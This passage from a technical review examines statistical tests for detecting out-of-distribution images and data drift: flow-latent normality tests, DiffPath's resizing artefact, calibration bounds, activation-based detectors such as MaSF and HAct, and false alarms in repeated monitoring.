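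An ablation replaced the rule for combining AD and CV, which takes the maximum of their quantiles, with DoSE's density estimates. The AUROC fell from 0.946 to 0.915 against house numbers and from 0.671 to 0.615 against faces. A density estimate also penalises unusually low values, which would catch latent vectors that look more Gaussian than those of ordinary images. Such vectors were evidently not common enough here to make up for the loss of sensitivity to high values, although the two rules also differ in how they combine the evidence.

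### Corrupted photographs

CIFAR-10-C contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage at several levels of severity. Bomatter and colleagues pooled the levels and measured how well each method separated damaged photographs from clean ones. The table shows the AUROCs for eight kinds of damage.

| Corruption | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
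| Contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Pixelation | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| *Average of all 19* | *0.59* | *0.69* | *0.78* | *0.85* |

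Signal in the Noise has the highest average score and never scores below 0.60, while each of the other methods scores below 0.5 at least once. But DoSE scores higher on seven of the 19 corruptions, including contrast and most kinds of added noise, which even plain likelihood detects almost perfectly.

AD was more sensitive to changes of brightness, while the spectral test did much better on motion blur and pixelation, both of which correlate neighbouring pixels. The two statistics were chosen to complement each other in this way, and a detector with AD alone would have missed many blurred and pixelated photographs.

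The high score for JPEG compression is welcome only in some applications. Compression leaves the subject of a photograph easy to recognise, and a hospital that changes its image software might get many alarms about scans that doctors and classifiers can still read. An alarm is useful when a small technical change does harm a classifier, but the detector cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Plain backgrounds

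The patches of constant background that remain visible in the latent vectors can make AD very large. If a patch covers a quarter of the picture and all its latent coordinates take nearly the same value, the empirical distribution function jumps by 0.25 at that value. The reference distribution function is continuous, so the two must differ by at least 0.125 on one side of the jump. That difference is five times the KS threshold for 3,072 coordinates, and AD is also sensitive to it.

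Even photographs from CIFAR-10, the flow's training distribution, leave such patches. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the patches come from the architecture of their network, a U-Net, which processes an image at several resolutions and passes fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. They did not test other architectures.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps, have a similar fault. *There and Back Again* (2024) tested six of them by running them backwards with DDIM, a deterministic sampling method, to turn images into noise. The resulting vectors still contained patterns from the image and differed measurably from independent Gaussian noise. Some of the models worked on pixels and others on compressed versions of images, so changing one flow's architecture may not be enough to fix the problem.

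Calibration keeps the overall false positive rate at the level the user set, because the calibration set also contains photographs with plain backgrounds. But the false alarms fall mainly on plain images, and an out-of-distribution image has to look even less Gaussian than the plainest calibration images to stand out.

### DiffPath and the resizing artefact

Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, observed that diffusion models trained on ImageNet or on celebrity faces turned images from other datasets into something close to standard normal noise. If that were exactly true, a test on the final noise could not detect these images. Their method, DiffPath, therefore measures the path from image to noise instead of testing the final noise. At ten points on the path, it records how fast the image is changing and how sharply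 the path bends, then compares these statistics with those of in-distribution images. The same diffusion model can be used for many different in-distribution datasets.

Bomatter and colleagues attribute the contradiction to the type of model, contrasting their deterministic, invertible flow with stochastic diffusion models. This explanation doesn't fit, because Heng and colleagues also used DDIM, which is deterministic. A better explanation is that Heng and colleagues judged the noise by eye, and AD can detect departures far too small to see. They also acknowledged that the noise sometimes contained features of the original image. The premise also cannot hold exactly, because an invertible map cannot turn both house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs into standard normal noise without losing the difference between them, which it must preserve.

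Path statistics may not carry over to flows like the one in *Signal in the Noise*. According to *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), ordinary flow-matching models move out-of-distribution inputs along straight paths that look just like those of valid data. This does not affect AD, which uses only the end of the path.

With a model trained on ImageNet, DiffPath reached an AUROC of 0.856 for distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers and 0.502, which is chance, for distinguishing them from faces. The AUROC for faces had been 0.999 before Heng and colleagues corrected a fault in how they resized the images. Their model accepted only images of 64 by 64 pixels. Enlarging the 32 by 32 CIFAR-10 photographs blurred them, while the larger photographs of faces stayed sharp when shrunk, so DiffPath had been separating blurry images from sharp ones.

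Their correction first shrinks the faces to 32 by 32, then enlarges both sets so that both are equally blurry. It reduced the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets from 0.942 to 0.850. Bomatter and colleagues avoided the fault by shrinking the faces to 32 by 32 and training their flows at that size.

Images of the same resolution can still carry different traces of processing. The faces were shrunk from larger photographs and may be sharper or smoother than same-sized images from another dataset. A detector that scores 0.97 on JPEG compression could well respond to such traces, as could the linear white-noise test. The AUROC of 0.910 for faces against CIFAR-10 may therefore be partly due to differences in how the two datasets were processed.

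### How strict the false positive control is

Bomatter and colleagues claim strict control of the false positive rate. The maximum of two quantiles needs its own calibration, because an image has two chances to score high. If AD and CV were independent on in-distribution images, flagging every score above 0.95 would give a false positive rate of $1 - 0.95^2$, or nearly 10 per cent. They therefore split the calibration set in half, using the first half to convert AD and CV to quantiles and the second to set the threshold for the maximum.

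They then prove an upper bound on the false positive rate. For $n$ calibration images and a chosen rate $\alpha$, the bound is

$$\alpha + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}},$$

and it is supposed to hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration images. With the 5,000 images they held out from CIFAR-10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the two extra terms come to 0.118 and 0.027. A detector set to 5 per cent is then guaranteed only to stay below about 19.6 per cent. Reducing the extra terms to one percentage point would take about a million calibration images.

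The proof also uses $\delta$ twice. Each of the two terms can fail with probability $\delta$, so the bound holds with probability $1 - 2\delta$, or 90 per cent in this example. Raising this to 95 per cent increases the extra terms from 0.146 to 0.157.

In practice the control is much better than this. On the CIFAR-10 test images, the measured false positive rate stayed close to the chosen one at every level. The larger of the two extra terms allows for errors in the quantiles from the first half of the calibration set, but these errors don't affect the false positive rate. The new image and the 2,500 images in the second half go through the same conversion, so once that conversion is fixed, the usual ranking argument applies to them. The rule flags the new image if it ranks in the top 126 of the 2,501, which gives a false positive rate of 5.04 per cent, averaged over calibration sets and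 ignoring ties. For any one calibration set, the rate will usually lie between about 4.2 and 5.9 per cent.

The claim of control is therefore sound, although the published bound is a poor guide to how precise that control is. The held-out images were also used to choose which version of the trained network to keep, so they are not quite as independent of the network as the argument requires, but this is a minor problem. More seriously, the guarantee covers only new images from the same distribution as the calibration set.

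The split also makes it safe to combine statistics that are not independent. Calibration on the second half worked both for AD with CV and for AD with KS. Tippett's method, which assumes independence, would set the 5 per cent threshold at a quantile of $\sqrt{0.95}$, or about 0.975. This worked almost as well for AD and CV, which suggests that the two are nearly independent on in-distribution images, but it was far too cautious for AD and KS, which measure much the same thing. With two identical statistics, it would flag only 2.5 per cent of in-distribution images.

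### The analysis of missed detections

No calibration on in-distribution data can guarantee power, since some out-of-distribution input can evade any such test. Bomatter and colleagues therefore analyse missed detections for one family of out-of-distribution data. They define its density by reweighting the in-distribution density,

$$p_{\text{OOD}}(x) = a^{-D}\, e^{-\frac{1-a^2}{a^2}\lVert x\rVert^2}\, p_{\text{ID}}(x),$$

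and state that the latent vectors then follow $N(0, a^2 I)$, a Gaussian with standard deviation $a$ in every direction.

As printed, the formula does not give this result. An invertible flow preserves the ratio of two densities, so the weight has to equal the density of $N(0, a^2 I)$ divided by that of $N(0, I)$ at the latent vector $z$:

$$\frac{a^{-D} e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/(2a^2)}}{e^{-\lVert z\rVert^2/2}} = a^{-D}\, e^{-\frac{1-a^2}{2a^2}\lVert z\rVert^2}.$$

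The exponent should have a factor of one half and use the length of the latent vector instead of the length of the image. Without these changes, the weighted density generally doesn't integrate to 1.

The correction is easy, but it changes what the analysis is about. Bomatter and colleagues motivate the weighting by the intuition that out-of-distribution data lie in the tails of the data distribution. In the corrected version, these data are assumed to lie in the tails of the latent distribution instead, and which images lie there depends on the flow.

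The rest of the argument leads to the conclusion that missed detections depend mainly on AD. The spectral test ignores the overall scale of the latent vector, so it cannot detect a change in standard deviation. If AD and CV are independent and the false positive rate is 5 per cent, adding the spectral test prevents only about one in 40 of the misses that AD would make at the same threshold. The derivation needs some independence of this kind because it assumes that CV behaves the same way on in-distribution and out-of-distribution vectors that pass AD.

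AD is also not the best test for the chosen family. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the most powerful test uses the ratio of the two densities. Because the weight depends on $z$ only through its length, this test is a threshold on the latent length for a given $a$. A test of length would therefore miss fewer of these images than AD does. AD has the advantage in detecting departures that leave the length unchanged, which this analysis does not cover.

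### Fit of the flow

A badly fitted flow can make a calibrated detector useless, though it does not raise the detector's false positive rate. *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing* (Kurscheidt and Vergari, 2026) addresses this problem with a goodness-of-fit test that has two uses. One is to check the flow on a whole held-out dataset. The test computes a p-value for each image from a statistic of its latent vector, and if the flow fits, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many small p-values mean the flow does not turn ordinary images into Gaussian noise.

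For the second use, detecting single out-of-distribution inputs, Kurscheidt and Vergari recalibrate the test statistic. They report that the resulting p-values work as a detection score when the flow fits well enough. Bomatter and colleagues claim robustness only for the false positive rate, so this condition does not contradict their claim. Checking the p-values on held-out data before deployment would show whether a flow has a problem like the one with plain backgrounds.

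### Repairs to likelihood

Other recent work keeps the likelihood and changes what goes into the flow. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a formula for the difference in average log density between in-distribution data $P$ and out-of-distribution data $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \Vert P_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(P \Vert P_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P).$$

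House numbers are plain images, and their low entropy $H(Q)$ can make the difference negative even when the model fits $P$ well. Adding random noise to an image raises its entropy, so SPEM adds more noise to images that look less like the training data and then computes the likelihood as usual. It measures the resemblance by comparing features from a network already trained on ImageNet.

The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.026 to 0.992, and against faces from 0.635 to 0.983. But the resemblance score without the flow reached 0.995 and 0.989. When Kim and Yoon replaced the image with pure noise whose strength depended on the resemblance score, the results were just as good. The pretrained network accounted for nearly all of the performance on these datasets, and it had been trained on a large collection of photographs that were not used to train the flow in Signal in the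 Noise. The flow did help in a simulation with a deliberately weak resemblance score, raising the AUROC from 0.76 to about 0.8. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats the resemblance score.

In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) estimated the density of features instead of pixels. They trained a diffusion model on the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 classifier and used a deterministic path to compute the density of each feature vector. They also scored inputs by the density of the final noise vector alone, which depends only on the vector's length.

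With CIFAR-10 as the training data, this test of length reached an AUROC of 0.885 against CIFAR-100, a pair on which most tests had failed when applied to pixel-based flows. Comparing an input's features with its nearest neighbours in the training data did slightly better, at 0.897. The classifier learned its features from class labels, which the flows did not use, so the comparison is uneven. Still, the result shows that the choice of which numbers to test matters at least as much as the choice of test.

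The approach did not scale well. On ImageNet-200, the test of length averaged 0.59 against similar datasets and 0.71 against more distant ones, while a single Gaussian fitted to the same features scored 0.71 and 0.77. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small or poorly tuned for a dataset with 200 classes.

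## Experiments on the activations of a single input in a classifier

Training pushes a flow's latent vectors towards a standard normal distribution, so a test on a single input can use that distribution as its reference. The activations of an ordinary classifier, which are the numbers its layers produce, are not trained to follow a particular distribution, and the logits of the Bayesian digit classifier failed tests of normality. Detectors for classifiers therefore compare a new input's activations with values stored from in-distribution images.

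A single stored distribution for all features together would miss many changes. If a new image swaps the values of a feature that is usually near 0.1 and one that is usually near 4, the pooled histogram stays the same. Comparing the pooled features with a formula is no better, because many networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If 60 per cent of an image's features are zero, the KS gap from any continuous reference is at least 0.3, five times the printed threshold for 512 features.

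Storing a separate distribution for each feature solves these problems, but the features still depend on one another, so the final threshold also has to be set using in-distribution images.

### A p-value for every channel

Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection*, built a detector of this kind for convolutional networks. A convolutional layer's output consists of channels, each a grid of numbers showing how strongly one learned pattern appears at each position in the image. Their best version, MaSF, has five steps:

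1. Take the largest value in each channel's grid, for every convolutional and fully connected layer.
2. Find where this value falls among the same channel's values on training images of the predicted class. Unusually low and unusually high values both give a small p-value.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer using Simes' test.
4. Combine the layers using Fisher's method, which adds up $-2\ln q$ over the layers' values $q$.
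5. Compare the total with the totals of held-out images of the predicted class, which gives the final p-value.

Simes' test sorts the $m$ p-values of a layer and computes

$$\min_i \frac{m\,q_{(i)}}{i}.$$

The Simes test is closely related to the KS test. On in-distribution images, each channel's p-value is roughly uniform between 0 and 1, so the share $F_m(t)$ of p-values at or below $t$ should be close to $t$. The KS statistic is the largest difference between $F_m(t)$ and $t$, while the Simes value is one divided by the largest ratio $F_m(t)/t$. Suppose 5 of a layer's 512 channels have p-values of 0.0004 and the rest look ordinary. The Simes value is then at most $512 \times 0.0004/5$, or 0.041, but these 5 channels contribute only about 0.01 to the difference that KS measures.

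Haroush and colleagues used DenseNet and ResNet networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or images of house numbers. They tested each network on three other datasets, giving 18 pairs of network and dataset. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, MaSF detected 96 per cent of OOD images on average, compared with 47 per cent for the highest softmax probability and 86 per cent for a detector using Mahalanobis distances. GRAM came closest, at 95 per cent. It multiplies activations together and measures how far the results fall outside their range on training images. MaSF was about 35 times as fast as GRAM.

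Using each channel's mean instead of its maximum lowered MaSF's average from 96 to 91 per cent, and using only one layer near the output lowered it to 65 per cent at best. Using a random tenth of the channels lowered it only to 95 per cent. Haroush and colleagues also tested the steps of a simplified version of GRAM. It caught 55 per cent when it added up the channels' values directly, and 89 per cent when it first put the channels on a common scale by measuring how far each one was outside its own usual range. Replacing GRAM's products with simple maxima then raised the figure to 92 per cent.

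### How far the p-values can be trusted

To allow comparison with earlier work, Haroush and colleagues used training images even for the reference in step 5, so the figures above have no guarantee on the false positive rate. They repeated 12 of the 18 comparisons with held-out images. The average power on those 12 was 98.1 per cent, the same as before, and the p-values of new in-distribution images were close to uniform.

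Misclassified images complicate the guarantee. If the network mistakes a dog for a cat, step 5 compares the dog with cats, and the test may reject an in-distribution image. For a test at level $\alpha$, Haroush and colleagues give the bound

$$\alpha\,P(\text{correct}) + P(\text{wrong})$$

on the false positive rate. Their proof assumes that correctly classified images fail no more often than their class as a whole, which need not be true. Without this assumption the bound is $\alpha + P(\text{wrong})$. For a classifier with 77 per cent accuracy and a 5 per cent level, that is 28 per cent. One solution, which they prove valid, is to compute a p-value for every class and reject only if the largest is below $\alpha$. Another is to calibrate the predicted-class score on held-out images of all classes, including the misclassified ones.

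Step 5 needs stored totals because the layers are dependent. Haroush and colleagues found strong correlations between neighbouring layers, and in DenseNet between distant ones too. Fisher's total would exceed 92.8 on 5 per cent of in-distribution images if 36 layers were independent, but on 28 per cent if all 36 always gave the same p-value. Keeping the rate at 5 per cent would then require a threshold of about 216, which would reduce the test's power.

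The number of stored images also limits the detector. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a two-sided p-value can't be much smaller than 0.0004, and five channels at this minimum bring the Simes value of a 512-channel layer below 0.05. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, so the smallest p-value is about 0.004, and it takes 41 channels at that minimum to bring the Simes value below 0.05. Haroush and colleagues blame this shortage of images for several of MaSF's weaker results on CIFAR-100.

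MaSF also did poorly when the OOD images resembled the training images. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, it caught 5.7 per cent of OOD images, barely more than its false positive rate, while the highest softmax probability caught 17.6 per cent. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on random noise, MaSF caught all of the noise images and softmax caught none. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share, but noise produces abnormal activations from the first layer on.

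Giving the last layer a quarter of the total weight improved detection when the datasets were similar. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-100, power rose to 42 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for softmax. Average power over the original 18 pairs fell by about two percentage points. But with half the weight on the last layer, the test detected no OOD images for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, even from the easy datasets. Too many in-distribution images had the lowest possible p-value in that layer, so no threshold could separate them from OOD images at a false positive rate of 5 per cent.

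### Activation histograms

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi (2023), in *HAct*, compared whole distributions instead of one number per channel. Their method looks at the connections into a layer. If $x_j$ is an input to the layer and $W_{ij}$ is the weight connecting it to unit $i$, the connection contributes $A_{ij} = \lvert W_{ij}x_j \rvert$. The detector then works as follows:

1. Make a histogram of all the values $A_{ij}$ in the layer, leaving out those below a small cutoff $\varepsilon$.
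2. In advance, compute an average histogram for each class from training images.
3. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the new image's histogram and the average for its predicted class.
4. Repeat this for two or three layers near the output, and flag the image if the distance is too large in any of them.

In one dimension, the simplest Wasserstein distance is the area between two distribution functions. KS tables would be useless here. The last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet has 2,048 inputs and 1,000 outputs, which gives about two million values of $A_{ij}$ and a nominal KS threshold of 0.001, but only the 2,048 inputs change from image to image because the weights are fixed.

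Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tested HAct with ImageNet as the training data and photographs of plants and animals, two collections of scenes and a set of textures as the out-of-distribution inputs. With a ResNet-50 and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, HAct detected 99.97 per cent of these images on average, and its AUROC was 0.9998. The best earlier method in their comparison detected 79 per cent.

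They chose the cutoff $\varepsilon$ by its accuracy on the same OOD datasets, but this choice can't explain the result, because the figures hardly changed over a wide range of positive cutoffs. Having a cutoff did matter, since the share caught fell to 77 per cent when the histogram of the convolutional layer included the near-zero values.

The results were much less striking when both sets of images came from the same source. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi trained a small network on eight classes of CIFAR-10 and used the other two, deer and ships, as OOD data. Their best version caught 76 per cent of the OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.94. With only the last layer's histogram, the AUROC was 0.67. The small network may partly explain these weaker results. But images from separate collections can also differ in how they were resized or compressed, which had inflated DiffPath's results. The paper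 reports no check for such differences on ImageNet, and this check is important because detection was near-perfect on all four datasets.

### Distances to neighbouring images

A third approach compares distances between images in feature space. Sevillano, Luengo and Herrera (2025), in *STOOD-X Methodology*, do this in four steps:

1. Compute the new image's features, and let the classifier predict its class.
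2. Find the 500 training images of that class with the most similar features, and record their distances from the new image. The distance depends only on the angle between feature vectors.
3. For each of these 500 neighbours, record the distances to its own 500 nearest neighbours.
4. Run a Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test of whether the distances in step 2 tend to be larger than those in step 3, and use the p-value as the score.

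The test ranks all the distances together. Its statistic is equivalent to the AUROC, the probability that a random distance from the first group exceeds one from the second, which should be near 0.5 if the groups have the same distribution. Unlike KS, the test can miss a difference in spread that leaves this probability at 0.5. This matters little here, since an unfamiliar image should be further from its neighbours than they are from theirs.

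The p-value is harder to justify. The 500 distances are not independent, because they all start from the same image. If that image's features are slightly unusual, all the distances grow together. An ordinary image can therefore easily exceed a probability of about 0.52, which would be enough to reject at the 5 per cent level if the distances were independent. Sevillano and colleagues also treat the p-value as the chance that the image is in-distribution, but a p-value cannot give that chance. It can still serve as a score with a calibrated threshold.

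They used OpenOOD, a standard set of benchmarks that separates near OOD data, which resemble the training images, from far OOD data. The table lists the AUROC for near data first, then for far data. ViT is a vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet. Of the other methods, ODIN rescales the logits and slightly alters the input before computing softmax, kNN uses the distance to a nearby training image, and ViM combines features with logits.

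| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 0.80, 0.87 | 0.80, 0.79 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.64, 0.76 |
| kNN | 0.91, 0.93 | 0.80, 0.82 | 0.70, 0.89 | 0.74, 0.91 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.83 | 0.81, 0.88 | 0.80, 0.93 |
| ViM | 0.89, 0.93 | 0.75, 0.82 | 0.65, 0.92 | 0.77, 0.93 |
| STOOD-X | 0.90, 0.92 | 0.80, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.82, 0.92 |

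STOOD-X scores best in only one case, near out-of-distribution data with the vision transformer, where it leads relative Mahalanobis by about 0.02. Sevillano and colleagues chose the share of features to use by how well STOOD-X scored on the near benchmarks, which slightly favours their method. The score they report is also a little higher than any they give for 500 neighbours in their tuning experiments, and is closer to their result with 5,000.

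The larger lead over kNN, 0.08 on the same data, may come from comparing the image's distances with those of its neighbours. A simple ratio of average distances would make the same comparison without a statistical test, but Sevillano and colleagues did not try such a ratio.

An earlier method, *p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022), used analysis of variance and t-tests on the distances to an image's nearest neighbours in several layers to check whether one class was clearly closer than the others. If none was, the system declined to classify the image. A small p-value therefore favours accepting the image, the opposite of its meaning in MaSF. The method combined the layers' p-values by doubling their average, which gives a valid p-value however the layers depend on each other, provided that each layer's p-value is valid.

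These tests detect ambiguous images, but they can miss an image that is far from all the training data yet clearly closest to one class. Dziedzic and colleagues showed this with a network trained on three clusters of points. Points from a distant fourth cluster passed the t-tests, but combining the tests with a limit on the distance from the predicted class rejected every point.

Dziedzic and colleagues tested the methods on eight pairs of real image datasets, with each method set to accept about the same share of in-distribution images. Their method accepted the fewest OOD images on three pairs, softmax confidence on three others, and an older neighbour-based method on the remaining two. The doubled average is also very cautious. A strict version rejected 10 per cent of ordinary MNIST digits, although the network classified about 99 per cent of them correctly.

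### Distribution tests as inputs to a second network

*Using Anomaly Feature Vectors* (Manohar-Alers, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes DeClaW, a system that detects adversarial images by giving the results of distribution tests to another neural network. It reduces 40,960 activations from one late layer to 176 numbers. These include p-values from KS tests and other two-sample tests, counts of unusually low and high activations, and histogram bar heights. They also include three Wasserstein distances from a reference histogram, one each for the left tail, the centre and the right tail.

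The second network learned from clean CIFAR-10 images and images altered by 11 known attacks. On new examples, it correctly identified 93 per cent of the clean images and 96 per cent of the altered ones. With CIFAR-100 and no further tuning, the figures were 79 and 88 per cent. Because the network trained on the same kinds of attack, these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar inputs. Manohar-Alers and colleagues also did not test the detector against attackers who knew about it.

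They do not report a ranking of the 176 numbers or an experiment that removes any of them, so the contribution of the KS p-values and the separate tail distances is unknown. The one number they single out as separating clean from altered images well is the sum of the absolute standardised activations.

The KS p-values would probably detect out-of-distribution inputs better under a different design. The KS test compares an input's activations with the average of each activation over 10,000 clean images. Averaging removes most of the variation found in a single image, so clean images can differ from this reference too. The test also uses only a small random sample of the activations. The histograms stop at three standard deviations, which leaves out the extreme values that a test of the tails would normally rely on.

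### Mean, spread and maximum

Most current detectors use even less information about each channel. A typical network averages each channel's grid into a single feature before its final classification layer, and scores such as kNN use only these averages. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo et al., 2026) restores some of the discarded information by replacing each channel's mean with either its maximum or $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The new features are then passed to an existing detector.

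The table shows their results, averaged over five far OOD datasets, for Swin-B, a transformer trained on ImageNet. Power is measured at a false positive rate of 5 per cent. The energy score is $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, where $z_k$ are the logits, and GEN is computed from the softmax probabilities.

| Score | Power | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 39% | 0.82 |
| Energy | 22% | 0.62 |
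| GEN | 50% | 0.87 |
| ViM | 40% | 0.86 |
| kNN on means | 31% | 0.87 |
| kNN on maxima | 33% | 0.85 |
| kNN on means plus spread | 63% | 0.92 |

Adding the spread doubled the power of kNN. On textures, power rose from 45 to 82 per cent, but on scene photographs from the Places collection it rose only from 19 to 34 per cent, so many OOD images still went undetected. The maximum did not help much with this network, although it had been clearly better than the mean in MaSF. Hassan and colleagues also found that the best score to combine with their features depended on the network. Distances worked best with Swin-B and ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, and energy-based scores worked best with older networks such as ResNet-50. The gains with ResNet-50 were smaller. On near OOD data, the share of missed images fell by less than 3 per cent of its previous value.

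None of these experiments shows that a full distribution test improves detection beyond what the mean, spread and maximum achieve. HAct comes closest to such a test, but Mondal and Sundaramoorthi compared its histograms with other detectors, not with simple summaries of the same values. Haroush and colleagues compared Simes with Fisher but did not try KS or AD on the channel p-values.

A separate test on each channel would have little data. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, each channel has only 49 values, in a 7 by 7 grid. Even if these values were independent, a KS test against a known reference distribution would reject at the 5 per cent level only if the empirical and reference distribution functions differed by at least about 0.19 at some point. A single very high activation changes the empirical distribution function by only 0.02, but it can change the maximum greatly.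 Pooling channels would give a larger sample, but the test would have to account for the differences in scale and the dependence that MaSF was built to handle.

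## False alarms in continuous monitoring

Most of the experiments on groups of inputs tested each batch once. A monitoring system tests many features in every time window for as long as the model is in use. With 100 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 0.994.$$

A system that ran these tests every day would raise a false alarm on all but about two days of the year.

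The Bonferroni correction over features limits the probability of a false alarm to 5 per cent a day but does not account for repeating the tests every day. At 5 per cent a day, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 79 per cent, and the expected number in a year is about 18. Limiting the probability to 5 per cent for the whole year requires dividing the significance level by 365 as well, so each of the 100 daily tests runs at a level of 0.0000014. This reduces power only moderately. In large samples, the KS threshold rises from $2.04/\sqrt{n}$ to $2.66/\sqrt{n}$, so a window has to be about 1.7 times as large to detect the same shift.

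Testing less often is another way to reduce false alarms. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* points out that small hospitals may have to choose between frequent tests and sensitive ones. A department with 20 scans a day could test them daily in batches of 20 or monthly in batches of 600. Against a large reference set, a KS test on one feature at the 5 per cent level raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.29 for 20 scans, or 0.055 for 600. The monthly test detects smaller shifts and gives fewer false alarms, but a sudden fault can go unnoticed for weeks.

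False alarms can also cluster, because a monitor usually compares every window with the same stored reference set. If that set is the same size as one window, it contributes half of the variance in the gap between the two, and its sampling error is the same every day. An unrepresentative reference set can then cause alarms day after day even when the input distribution hasn't changed.

### A simulated month

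Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured false alarms under repeated testing. The data came from Adult Income, a census dataset with about 30,000 usable records and 14 features, so the tests ran on a model's inputs and not on numbers inside a network. Each simulated month had 30 daily batches, drawn at random from the same data as the reference, which made every alarm a false one. Batches ranged from 50 to 500 records, and Singh ran each setting with five random seeds. There were five detectors:

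- KS on each feature, at the 5 per cent level.
- MMD, which compares whole records, at the same level.
- Least-squares density difference (LSDD), which also compares whole records, at the same level.
- The population stability index (PSI), a standard measure in credit scoring. It sorts a feature into ten bins and computes $\sum_j (p_j - q_j)\ln(p_j/q_j)$ from the old and new shares. The alarm threshold was 0.2.
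- Adversarial validation, a domain classifier like the one Rabanser and colleagues tried, which raises an alarm if its AUROC reaches 0.6.

Singh also ran KS, MMD and LSDD with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows the average number of days out of 30 with an alarm without the correction.

| Detector | 50 records | 100 | 150 | 200 | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
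| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

PSI fails on small batches because its threshold ignores sample size. Under the theory in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026), PSI times the batch size approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of 9 when there are ten bins, no drift and a large reference set. PSI therefore averages 0.18 in a batch of 50, just below the alarm threshold. At 100 records, the approximation predicts alarms on at most a quarter of days, far fewer than the 29 in 30 that Singh observed. Rare categories probably explain the excess, since the logarithm in PSI becomes very large when a category almost disappears from a small batch.

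The KS tests gave surprisingly few false alarms. Fourteen independent tests at the 5 per cent level should give an alarm on about 15 days out of 30, and even corrected tests could give alarms on 1.5. Singh writes that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results for KS, LSDD and MMD are identical with and without it at every batch size. The "uncorrected" KS tests may already have included the correction, because Singh lists the alibi-detect library among the software, and its KS detector applies Bonferroni by default (Seldon, *alibi_detect.cd.ks*). The KS test also rejects less often than its nominal level on categorical features with few distinct values, and many of the 14 features are of this kind.

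The other two tests show a similar discrepancy. Over all batch sizes and seeds, which add up to 1,500 simulated days, MMD raised 9 false alarms and LSDD raised 17. A 5 per cent level would give about 75, while the corrected level that Singh reports, 0.007, would give about 10. (The correct figure for 14 features is 0.0036. MMD and LSDD run only once a day, so they need no correction for the number of features.)

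To measure missed shifts, Singh raised the ages in the data by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years, phasing in the change over ten days. The table gives the percentage of those days with an alarm, followed by the average number of days until the first alarm.

| Detector | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 30, 7.4 | 68, 4.2 | 86, 2.2 | 90, 2.0 |
| PSI | 40, 5.2 | 66, 3.6 | 74, 3.2 | 84, 2.6 |
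| LSDD | 8, 7.0 | 48, 5.8 | 64, 4.4 | 74, 3.6 |
| Adversarial validation | 0, – | 0, – | 28, 8.2 | 46, 6.4 |
| MMD | 0, – | 0, – | 0, – | 0, – |

Singh concludes that the Bonferroni correction reduces sensitivity, but reports no detection rates with it. A rough calculation suggests that the loss would be modest for KS. With batches of 200, correcting for 14 features raises the gap needed for an alarm from 0.096 to 0.126. If ages are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 13.6 years, the smallest shift that produces this gap rises from 3.3 to 4.3 years. If a five-year shift builds up evenly over ten days, the correction delays detection by about two days.

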